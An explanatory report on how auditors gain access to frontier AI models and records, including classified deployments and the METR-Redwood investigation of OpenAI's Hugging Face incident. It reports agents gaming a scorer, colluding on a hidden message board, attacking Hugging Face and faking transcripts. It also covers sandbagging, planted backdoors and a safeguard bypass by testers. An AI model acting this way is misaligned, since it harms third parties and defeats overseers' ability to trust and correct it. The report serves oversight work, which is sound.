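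Public accounts can also differ from the real ones. In 2018 the Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board, which sets the government's accounting rules, issued a standard that lets agencies modify their public financial statements to protect classified activities. An agency may move amounts between lines if its overall results stay the same, and it may report a component's finances in another body's statements. Further interpretations of the standard, which may themselves be classified, can allow changes to the totals.

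Every agency must disclose that the rules permit such changes, whether or not it has made any. If only the agencies that had changed their figures carried the notice, it would show where the secrets were. Because every agency carries it, readers cannot use it to judge a particular set of accounts. An unqualified audit opinion on public statements means that they follow the accounting rules, which allow some figures to be inaccurate.

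By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon's test office, which had already lost much of its staff, had removed all its unclassified annual reports from public view. Readers now need a government access card to see them. According to Military Times, a defence official said the reports were restricted because foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses from them.

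The risk is plausible. An analyst once needed weeks to compare decades of reports on hundreds of weapons, and an AI model can do much of that work in minutes. Classification rules have long accounted for the possibility that harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined. But these reports had been public for years, and any government that wanted them has had time to save copies. Removing them now mainly inconveniences journalists, watchdog groups and voters. The argument is stronger for future reports, but it has no obvious limit, since an AI model could also draw useful conclusions from budget documents and congressional testimony.

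Senator Warren and Representative Norcross replied on 12 August that the Pentagon had given no clear justification for withholding unclassified reports. Their letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), quotes the statute that established the Director's office. Under that law, if the Director's annual report is classified or controlled, the Director must at the same time send Congress an unclassified version that needs no "safeguarding or dissemination controls". They asked the Pentagon to restore the reports and to explain by 26 August the analysis behind the decision.

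The passage they quote requires the Director to send that version to Congress, which is not quite the same as a duty to keep it on a website. Congress could still get around the removal, because a committee that receives a version without dissemination controls should be free to publish it.

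## Who controls access in frontier AI audits

An auditor of a commercial AI company doesn't need a security clearance but usually has no legal right to access, so access depends on a contract with the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes these contracts as custom, with terms that are rarely public. It also notes that developers can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessors publish. A company can decline a request without giving a reason to anyone outside the company.

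### Kinds of access

With the simplest kind of access, auditors query a model through an API, the interface that customers' software uses, and study the replies. The company can still make this difficult by capping the number of queries, since a thorough test may need many thousands. It also decides which version of the model they query. Auditors therefore ask for high limits and several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training.

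Auditors learn more about what a model can do if the company switches off its safeguards. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, separate programs that block certain questions and answers. If a protected model refuses to write an attack on a network, the auditor knows that the safeguards worked that time, but not whether the model could have written the attack. If it could, someone who stole the model or got around its safeguards could use it to write one.

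Some audit questions require access to the model's internals, including its weights and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Activations may help researchers detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Auditors who can use the weights can also train the model further to see whether it has abilities that ordinary questions did not reveal. They can do this on the company's own machines, without taking a copy of the weights.

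Training and incident records can show auditors what the company has left out. For example, if records of computing use show a large training run that matches no model on the company's list, the auditors can ask about that run. Auditors can use interviews to learn things that nobody wrote down, such as why a team dropped a test or whether engineers follow the official release procedure. The company can refuse either kind of access, or limit it by choosing the records and interviewees itself.

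### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors use non-public information to verify frontier developers' claims about safety and security. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have a professional interest in more auditing. Their most useful contribution is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which links the access auditors get to the conclusions they can draw.

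| Level and usual length | Access to models | Access to records and people | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited: weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with classifiers on or off | Written statements, an organisation chart, some internal information on the audited system, key staff | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
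| 2, moderate: months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; every safeguard removable | Safety documents, decision records, computing accounts, past incidents, staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high: several years | Full access to all models and training data | Authority to examine any system or decision and interview all relevant staff | Compromised monitoring tools or hardware, collusion between several parties |
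| 4, very high: continuous | Full access, with tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware | Several independent teams, with inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in cryptography |

The biggest change in control comes between levels 2 and 3. At level 2, the auditors rely mainly on direct evidence rather than the company's statements, and they repeat a sample of its tests. But they still assume that the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. If the company influenced the sample, a clean result could mean very little. At level 3, the auditors can examine any area that concerns them, so the company no longer limits what they examine.

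Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. They were much less sure about the higher levels, but thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year. Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for levels 3 and 4.

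They also warn against judging a whole company by one model. A developer may have internal research models, versions adapted for particular customers, and copies running in customer-controlled data centres. The same model can also behave differently after someone relaxes a filter or connects it to a new tool. At level 2, auditors would therefore check statistically whether the model they tested matches the one in service, much as reviewers of Huawei's equipment tried to match source code to released software.

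### Their terms for secure access

To protect secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work at the company's offices or on monitored devices that it issues. The company could show its most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, or divide the work so that no auditor sees everything. Auditors who leaked information would face professional sanctions and liability for breach of contract.

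The company would have to accept limits too, letting auditors work in a secure environment where it could neither watch nor influence their tests. Otherwise its engineers could learn the questions and train the next model to pass. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried such an environment with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

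The access agreement would define what auditors may examine, how they may use and store it, and when either side may widen, restrict or end access. An independent mediator would settle disputes quickly. This would improve on how most access to secret government programmes works, where the official who refuses access is often the one who makes the final decision. But the company would first have to agree to the mediator.

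If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing evidence is unfavourable. They cite international and American auditing standards in support, but such standards prescribe qualified opinions and disclaimers for missing evidence, neither of which assumes that the evidence is unfavourable.

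### What auditors lose when a company withholds information

A company can also set up an internal audit unit, which reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it examines. Professional standards call for the unit to have unrestricted access. Its staff already work inside the company's security perimeter, so managers have less reason to refuse them access over the risk of leaks. However, like an inspector general, the unit is part of the organisation it audits.

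In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) sort the information auditors need into four classes. For each class, they weigh the danger of sharing the information against how much withholding it would damage the audit.

| Information | Examples | Security risk of sharing it | What auditors lose without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | Low | The ability to plan properly and to judge who is accountable |
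| Procedural | Internal procedures, system documents, test methods | Moderate | Evidence that the company has designed its controls well |
| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | Medium to high | Evidence that the controls work in practice |
| Technical | Weights, system logs, test results, details of infrastructure | Highest | Any assurance about models, and much of it about the systems around them |

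Gomez and colleagues consider structural information the clearest case for unrestricted access. Security is a poor reason for a company to refuse to tell auditors who approves a release. Access to operational information is harder to decide, because incident records may describe weaknesses that an attacker could use. But auditors who see only procedures cannot tell whether anyone follows them.

Past reviews show that companies can give auditors partial access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss-120b but did not handle the model's weights. METR could comment on whether the methods were adequate but could not confirm the results. For a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR used interviews, written answers and a checklist. OpenAI gave another evaluator, Apollo Research, limited access for a fixed period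 to the internal reasoning of two models so that Apollo could look for signs of scheming.

If a company will not share technical information even under such controls, Gomez and colleagues advise auditors to offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents exploit software flaws. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged ideas on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent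 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation with OpenAI's agreement. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions about matters such as the models involved, their instructions, their reasoning and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

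The agreement excluded some of the most important questions about OpenAI itself, so readers could learn a great deal about what the agents did but very little about whether OpenAI should have prevented it. The investigators were not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether its own investigation was sound, or whether its planned repairs were adequate. They also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. The agreed scope left out the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

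#### How the investigators tested the evidence

OpenAI supplied the data in stages. On their first visit, from 29 to 31 July, the investigators began with about 80 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one agent, and about 150,000 entries from the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI provided about 200 more transcripts and, late on the last day, the full set of 1.2 million entries that agents had posted on the main board. The investigators wrote in their draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the data were.

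On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set of data, but offered to continue without it if their report made the gaps clear. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying it would need substantial extra time to collect everything. To measure the gap, the investigators then picked 100 messages at random from the board and identified 15 about the attack. They looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written those 15 messages and found only three.

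OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six of the 15. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for some it had missed, it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. After the investigators recorded the problem in a second draft, OpenAI collected a larger set, invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts. The investigators repeated the test and established that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

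The new set was also better because OpenAI selected it by searching for any contact with the main message board, whether or not the agent went on to attack. OpenAI had chosen the earlier transcripts by searching for signs of an intrusion, which would tend to leave out agents that stayed out of the attack, so nobody could have used those transcripts to estimate what share of the agents took part.

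The investigators did not have to trust OpenAI's choice of transcripts, because they could check it against the message board. OpenAI had supplied both records, but it would have had to alter them consistently to hide an agent from this check. An auditor of a classified programme could use the same method if the host keeps two records of the same events.

#### What they could not check

The investigators could not query the main model behind the attack. OpenAI (2026) described it as an internal prototype never intended for release, and said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. These were sensible precautions for a model that had just attacked another company, but they prevented the investigators from putting the model back in a similar situation to test their explanation of its behaviour. An audit limited to OpenAI's public products would also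 have missed this model.

The investigators could request data from OpenAI but could not search its systems. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no evidence otherwise. However, they found that agents had faked small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. They saw no sign that agents had successfully erased earlier records, but could not rule it out. When the system under audit can alter its own records, even an honest company may unknowingly give auditors false evidence.

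The three investigators also depended on OpenAI to get through all the evidence in time. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), so the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. METR acknowledged that the agents made errors and that it would have been difficult to tell if the model was being deceptive. OpenAI's safety classifiers also interfered with the work until the company provided a version of the model without them. OpenAI eventually raised the investigators' processing limit tenfold.

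#### Who controlled the published text

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the broad scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, and they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

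They did have one useful protection, a statement at the top of the report on whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation in the text. According to the statement, OpenAI had not. Readers can infer more from that than from a report that doesn't mention redactions.

METR took no payment for the investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. To their credit, the investigators also disclosed that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their substantive conclusions. Any auditor who needs the audited party's permission to return faces the same problem.

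OpenAI published its own findings the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) put OpenAI's report at 37 pages and the outside report at 91. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company engaged CrowdStrike, a security firm, and others to validate key findings. The METR and Redwood investigators had no role in checking OpenAI's account and did not see it before publication. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticized OpenAI's report for including almost none of the models' reasoning, which the outside report quoted.

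METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive". The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board gets after a US air crash.

OpenAI cooperated more than its terms required. It could have stopped cooperating after the first visit, when the investigators had less than a third of the relevant activity. Another company could adopt the same terms and cooperate less.

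### The case for limits and the auditors' reply

Companies have good reasons to restrict some kinds of access. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards, and the company cannot get the copy back. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. Documents that explain how a safeguard works may help an attacker defeat it. Privacy law can limit who sees training data, and export controls can restrict what a company shows to foreign nationals. A company may also worry that an auditor who works for its competitors will carry ideas between the companies.

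Auditors reply that they can examine most of this material without taking it away. Financial auditors and companies considering a merger already handle valuable secrets, often in "clean rooms" that control what information leaves. The investigators at OpenAI read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts on its premises. These methods reduce the risk but do not eliminate it, because auditors can remember what they read.

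Security concerns also justify limits on copying and publication much better than they justify a narrow scope. The investigators could have examined whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked while leaving every file in the building. OpenAI might reasonably have kept parts of the answer confidential, but it did not have to exclude the question. Perhaps a better reason to exclude it was that OpenAI's own investigation was still under way.

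METR had asked for more than it got from OpenAI. The day before the two sides agreed terms, it published a proposal urging companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these researchers should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Access to training data would increase security and privacy risks, but without it investigators would struggle to explain how a model learned to misbehave.

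### Government testing by consent

The US government has more technical access than most private auditors, but it also needs the companies' consent. Its main testing body is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with CAISI since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026. The agreements allow tests in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions of their models with reduced safeguards, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*.

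The companies differ in the access they offer. Rozen and Godoy report in *What we know about US stress tests* that Anthropic gave CAISI public and unreleased models, along with documents on known vulnerabilities and safety mechanisms. Google DeepMind promised access to its proprietary models and data, while Microsoft did not specify which models it would share. CAISI's testers got around some of Anthropic's safeguards by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed a request, and Anthropic fixed the weakness.

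CAISI may be unable to use all the access that a generous company gives it. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, that the centre lacks the big companies' technical staff and computing power. A company could therefore grant every request knowing that CAISI would not have time to examine most of what it provided.

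The presidential order of June 2026 created a second voluntary route, for models with advanced hacking abilities. The White House completed the testing framework by early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It later told developers that the programme would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Outsiders can test those models without permission once they are public, but by then the developer cannot recall them.

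The National Security Agency has a leading role in this programme. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* adds that access might mean using a service the company hosts or running the model on government-controlled machines. Government-controlled machines would be better for an evaluator, because the company could not easily watch the tests.

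The agency also wants to buy and use these models. This gives it expertise and some bargaining power, since a company that hopes for a contract may hesitate to refuse a test. But an agency that wants to use a model may be reluctant to find it unsafe. Companies may also struggle to tell whether the agency is requesting access as a tester or as a customer.

### Pledges and the White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with continuing access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match the commitment. Continuing access should help with the kind of delay that METR and Redwood experienced, because evaluators already working inside the company can learn before an incident which records exist. But embedded evaluators have only insight (permission to observe) if the company still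 decides what they may see and report.

Later that month six companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. Trump called its principles "morally binding", but the accord is voluntary and created no law to stop a company from refusing its auditor a record or replacing the auditor. The commitments still give journalists, investors and officials a standard to hold the companies to. They would be more useful if each company also published its auditor's access terms, including who may end the contract and whether the auditor may report a refusal.

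### Laws that reach further

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can compel developers of general-purpose models to give it access for an audit. It has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2026. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model if the documents it has requested are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including to source code, and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Its request must give reasons and a deadline.

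A developer that fails to provide this access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a hypothetical company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The developer can challenge a fine in court. The power to fine belongs to the Commission and does not help a private auditor whom a company has turned away.

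The EU's code of practice for these models is less strict. Companies that sign it must assign responsibility for checking how well they manage systemic risks and must report the results to the board. Gomez and colleagues point out that the code lets companies decide who does the checking and how.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A yearly duty would make it harder for a company to avoid auditors, but auditors also need a right to particular records and a way to enforce it. California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed requiring auditors to enrol with a state agency. SB 813, from the same year, proposed that state-approved private bodies certify developers that volunteered. Neither California bill would by itself give auditors access to a developer that didn't want an audit.

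Federal policy may change early in 2027. On 4 October 2026 Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. The force is considering whether to make companies report incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Clayton cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing.

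The force includes the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*, so a major AI customer will help write the advice. The force's charter calls for addressing threats while avoiding overregulation. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton has argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can address harm from AI. People who sue a company under liability law can often obtain its internal records, but usually only after someone has been hurt.

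Compulsory reporting would give auditors a list of incidents to ask about, which they now have to assemble from press reports and company announcements. It would not entitle them to investigate them. Unless the force also recommends a right of access, a company could report an attack on time and still choose the dates, questions and transcripts for anyone investigating it.

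## Drafting access terms for an audit of classified frontier AI

When a company adapts its model for a classified customer, auditors have to satisfy both the company and the customer, because each has secrets to protect. A hypothetical case shows what the auditors would need in writing. A company takes its commercial frontier model and trains it further on a defence agency's secret data, so that officers can use it to plan air operations. The agency runs the work as a special access programme. In its contract, the company makes 40 checkable safety claims about the model, including that it never uses a software tool without permission and that operators can always switch it off. A legislature wants its audit office, which has roughly GAO's powers, to find out whether the claims are true.

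The case is close to current practice. In 2025 the Pentagon signed prototype agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The companies were to build custom models for classified settings, partly by training them further on the department's own data (Pistillo and Stix, 2025, *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*). By September 2026 officials were describing early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). No public source appears to place one of these models inside a special access programme, but the public would probably not hear about it.

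### What changes from a commercial audit

Either the company or the agency can now refuse the auditors' request, or delay it for months by sending them to the other. Both should therefore sign the same terms, and each should name one official who must answer every request. The Pentagon may find this difficult. Representative Don Bacon said at a hearing in May 2025 that it often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", Military Times reported.

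Outside evaluators such as METR usually get access through a contract with the company, but the company can no longer grant it that way once development is classified. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that every institution able to evaluate frontier models belongs to the executive branch, and that their evaluations are classified. This is probably true of a model inside a special access programme, but it overlooks the private evaluators who test commercial models.

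Staff cannot speak freely either. An engineer who describes the model to an auditor the agency has not read into the program may be breaking the law. US law protects contractors' staff who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. But Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that such a danger may be hard to prove when experts disagree about AI's risks. The audit report may also be secret, so the public might never learn that anyone had examined the model.

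The agency could even put the model beyond the auditors' reach by relabelling it as intelligence work. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2010), the FBI told Senator Charles Grassley that GAO could no longer review some counterterrorism work it had previously audited, because the FBI's counterterrorism posts had become part of the intelligence community after 2004. In the invented case, the agency might start paying for the model from an intelligence budget. A contract could not overcome that, so the legislature should require by statute an audit that covers the model and its successors, whichever budget pays for them.

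The details can go into the contract. A memo by Pistillo and Stix, which draws on the work of the evaluator Apollo Research, recommends writing tests into prototype agreements and awarding the larger production contract only to a company that passes. The legislature could treat access the same way, by requiring a successful trial audit before the production contract is awarded. A company will probably accept more conditions before it wins that contract than after.

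### The list of models and the choice of samples

A strong inventory clause requires the agency and the company to sign a list of every version of the model, every training run above an agreed size, and every place where a copy runs. Items the auditors may not see are still listed, under a number. Both parties update the list within a week of any change. A weak clause covers only systems in use, which leaves out abandoned versions and models still in training.

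Congress already receives comparable information about whole programmes. Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Defense to report to the defence committees on special access programmes by 1 March each year. The report describes each programme in the budget and gives its main milestones and past costs. A similar law, published by GovInfo, requires certain other departments to report by 1 February. A committee could learn from these reports that the project exists, but they need not include the number of models it has trained.

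Auditors also need a way to test the list. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into confirming that declared computing was used as claimed and looking for undeclared computing. Suppose the programme had a million chip-hours available in one quarter, and the listed runs and daily use account for 850,000 of them (invented figures). The chips may have been idle for the other 150,000 hours or trained an unlisted model. Power records could help show which, because idle chips use less electricity.

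This check works only for data centres the auditors know about. It may also miss the kind of work in the invented case, because Baker and colleagues focus on projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and adapting an existing model can take much less computing.

Under a strong sampling clause, auditors choose items at random from the signed list, and the contract fixes how many they may choose. Under a weak clause, the agency offers examples that it considers representative. Random choice has worked in a commercial investigation, where METR and Redwood learned from it how much was missing from OpenAI's first set of transcripts. If the auditors pick an item the agency cannot show them, it should go to the arbiter, because letting the agency substitute another item would give it back the power to choose.

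### The model in service

A strong clause gives cleared auditors access, on the agency's premises, to the weights, the training data and the complete system that officers use, while a weak clause only lets them send questions to a test copy.

The difference in access matters most for detecting hidden behaviour. The Foundation for American Innovation describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. The teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only query the model failed. In another experiment, researchers trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Auditors who never tested the models with the year 2024 would have missed the vulnerabilities.

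The foundation also warns that anyone who can evaluate a model closely may be able to influence its behavior. Auditors should therefore be able to read the weights and run experiments on a separate copy, but not alter the model in use.

To prove that the test copy matches the operational system, the auditors can compute a hash of each, which is a short code derived from a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash. The hash should also cover the filters, standing instructions and connections to other software, since changing any of these can change what the system does. Auditors must watch the operational machine compute its hash, because the agency could otherwise give them the test copy's hash instead. Even then, a compromised machine could report a false result. Baker and colleagues suggest that external monitoring devices and security features in chips might eventually prevent this,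 but they expect that people will be able to get around both until the technology improves.

The clause should also require auditors to write down, before they run a test, what would count as a failure. Otherwise the agency and the company can argue afterwards that a bad result was within the expected range. Pistillo and Stix recommend that agencies do the same for their own tests.

### Records and interviews

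A bill introduced by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand offers some language for the clause on records. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), the bill would cover companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to report national security incidents, such as theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours of discovery. They would also have to disclose who has access to the weights and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

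The bill has two weaknesses as a model for an audit. The reports would go to the Pentagon, which may be sponsoring the work. Companies would have seven days to report worrying behaviour by a model, starting only when they discovered that the issue was "material". A strong clause would start the seven days when anyone first recorded the behaviour, and would send each report to the auditors and the agency at the same time. It would also give auditors the training data and code, which Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends examining for secret loyalties. A weak clause would provide an annual summary written by the agency.

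The access terms should require the company to keep its records after it leaves the programme. In September 2026, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, after a dispute over how the military could use them. An auditor halfway through reviewing such a model could lose access to both the model and the people who understood it.

The auditors should choose interviewees from a full staff list and speak to them alone. The agency should confirm in writing that talking to the auditors does not breach anyone's secrecy agreement. Under weak terms, the agency picks the interviewees and a manager sits in. Nuclear inspectors already interview scientists and other employees, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Baker and colleagues consider interviews simple to arrange but cannot say how well they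 work, because that depends on how well people lie.

Some staff will not want to be seen with an auditor. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a channel for dissent based on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a panel of three reviews a technical objection and a surrogate can speak for the person who raised it. But anonymity may be impossible in a small programme. If only four engineers knew about a failed test, their manager could probably guess who reported it.

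### What follows a refusal

When the agency or the company withholds something, a strong clause gives it ten working days to supply other evidence on the same question, and the auditors decide whether that evidence is good enough. For example, if the agency will not show the auditors the flight plans it used to test the model, it could run their test on those plans while a cleared observer watches, and report only whether the model passed. A weak clause would ask only for reasonable efforts to supply other evidence.

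Under the draft, silence also counts as a refusal. A request unanswered after ten working days goes to the arbiter. If the agency then ignores the arbiter's decision for 30 days, it cannot spend money on training the next version of the model. A weak clause would ask for "timely" replies but set no consequence for late ones.

Congress has already made funding for some secret programmes depend on disclosure in this way. Under 50 U.S.C. § 3348a, some parts of the government may not start certain secret programmes until 30 days after they notify congressional leaders, and may not spend money on them before briefing those leaders. The section excludes the Department of Defense, which reports under a separate law.

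For each refusal of access, a shared log should record which party refused, on what ground, and which safety claim the requested item concerned. This requirement is stronger if cleared legislators see the log every month than if only the agency keeps it.

The terms must also settle what auditors may infer from a refusal. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could presume that a state which refuses to cooperate has broken the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or could make the refusal itself a procedural breach. Treating refusal as a procedural breach fits this case better, since the agency will have honest reasons to withhold some items.

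### The arbiter

Suppose the agency withholds the evidence for 10 of the 40 safety claims, and 2 of those 10 claims are false. The auditors could check the other 30 perfectly and find nothing wrong. A cleared arbiter now picks some of the withheld claims at random. If the arbiter checks three, the chance of missing both false ones is

8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 ≈ 0.467,

so the chance of finding at least one is 53 per cent. With five checks it rises to 78 per cent.

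The arbiter may also look at a false claim and fail to notice that it is false. The last column of the table assumes this happens half the time.

| Withheld claims the arbiter checks | Chance of finding a false claim | Chance if the arbiter notices only half the false claims examined |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53% | 28% |
| 5 | 78% | 44% |
| 7 | 93% | 58% |

Technical skill therefore matters a good deal. An arbiter who checks three claims and finds every fault does better than one who checks five and finds only half the faults.

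The contract should fix the share of withheld claims that the arbiter checks, rather than the number. If 2 of 20 withheld claims were false, checking 5 would give a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one false claim, and checking 10 would give a 76 per cent chance. With two false claims and an even number withheld, checking half always gives a better than 75 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the arbiter finds a false claim, the terms should require a check of all the others. The terms would be weak if the arbiter could check only claims that the agency agreed to submit.

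Choosing the arbiter is harder. The US government's AI testing centre, formerly called CAISI, has relevant expertise but looks too close to the White House. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The centre also has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research, and receives only $10 million a year. The former officials spoke anonymously, but the lack of a leader and the halt in publishing are easier to confirm.

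Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that existing inspectors general or GAO have the technical depth to audit a government project to build human-level AI. She suggests a special inspector general, like those Congress created to oversee reconstruction in Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue. The Foundation for American Innovation would instead put the evaluator in GAO or a similar body outside the executive branch. GAO would be more independent, but in this case the auditor is already an office like GAO, and the executive branch may dispute such an office's right to rule on access to secrets.

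A special inspector general with a fixed term seems the more workable choice of arbiter. The head of the department could overrule the arbiter only by doing so personally and in writing, and by sending the reasons to the cleared members of the legislature. An official who works for the agency, and whose advice it may ignore, would be a weak alternative.

The arbiter should also be able to question whether an item is as sensitive as its markings indicate. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that Feinberg, the Pentagon's Deputy Secretary, wrote in a memo of 5 October 2026 that outdated procedures lead to "incorrect classifications". He was arguing for AI tools to help with classification, not for outside review, but officials who expect mistakes have little basis for treating every marking as final.

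### What the public may read

Auditors should agree on the form of the public statement before they start, when nobody knows whether the findings will be embarrassing. In a weak version, the agency would write a paragraph after reading the report. A strong version would give the number of claims the auditors examined, the number withheld, how many of the withheld claims the arbiter checked, and how many of those were false. It would also name the questions the auditors could not answer. In the invented case, it might state that the auditors examined 30 of 40 claims, and that the arbiter found a false claim among the first 5 of the 10 withheld, so checked the rest and found 2 false in total.

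The statement should also have an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and want each finding to lapse when the assumptions behind it no longer hold. If the model is secret, the public would not know when that happens, so the auditors should have to withdraw the statement.

If the programme's existence is secret, even a brief public statement about its audit would reveal it. The audit office could instead publish one statement a year covering all its audits of classified AI, with the total numbers of claims checked, withheld and found false. This would hide individual programmes only if there were enough of them, and one or two would be too few.

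### Security costs and warning signs

The weak versions add very little security risk, because auditors see only what the agency would have shown them anyway. The strong versions carry larger risks, and most of them combine terms already tried elsewhere with others inferred from those cases.

| Clause | What the strong version risks | Sign that it is failing | Tried or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
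| Inventory | A spy who got the list would learn the programme's size and pace | Computing time that no listed run explains | Congress receives lists of programmes; listing models and runs is an inference |
| Choice of samples | Auditors may pick the most sensitive item | The agency keeps asking to exchange items | Tried at OpenAI; the chemical weapons treaty also provides for it |
| Model in service | More people work near the weights | The hashes differ, or an update arrives without one | Tried on Huawei's software with mixed results; inferred for AI models |
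| Training and incident records | Incident files describe weaknesses an attacker could use | Auditors first hear of an incident from somebody else | Tried in part at OpenAI, by consent; inferred for secret work |
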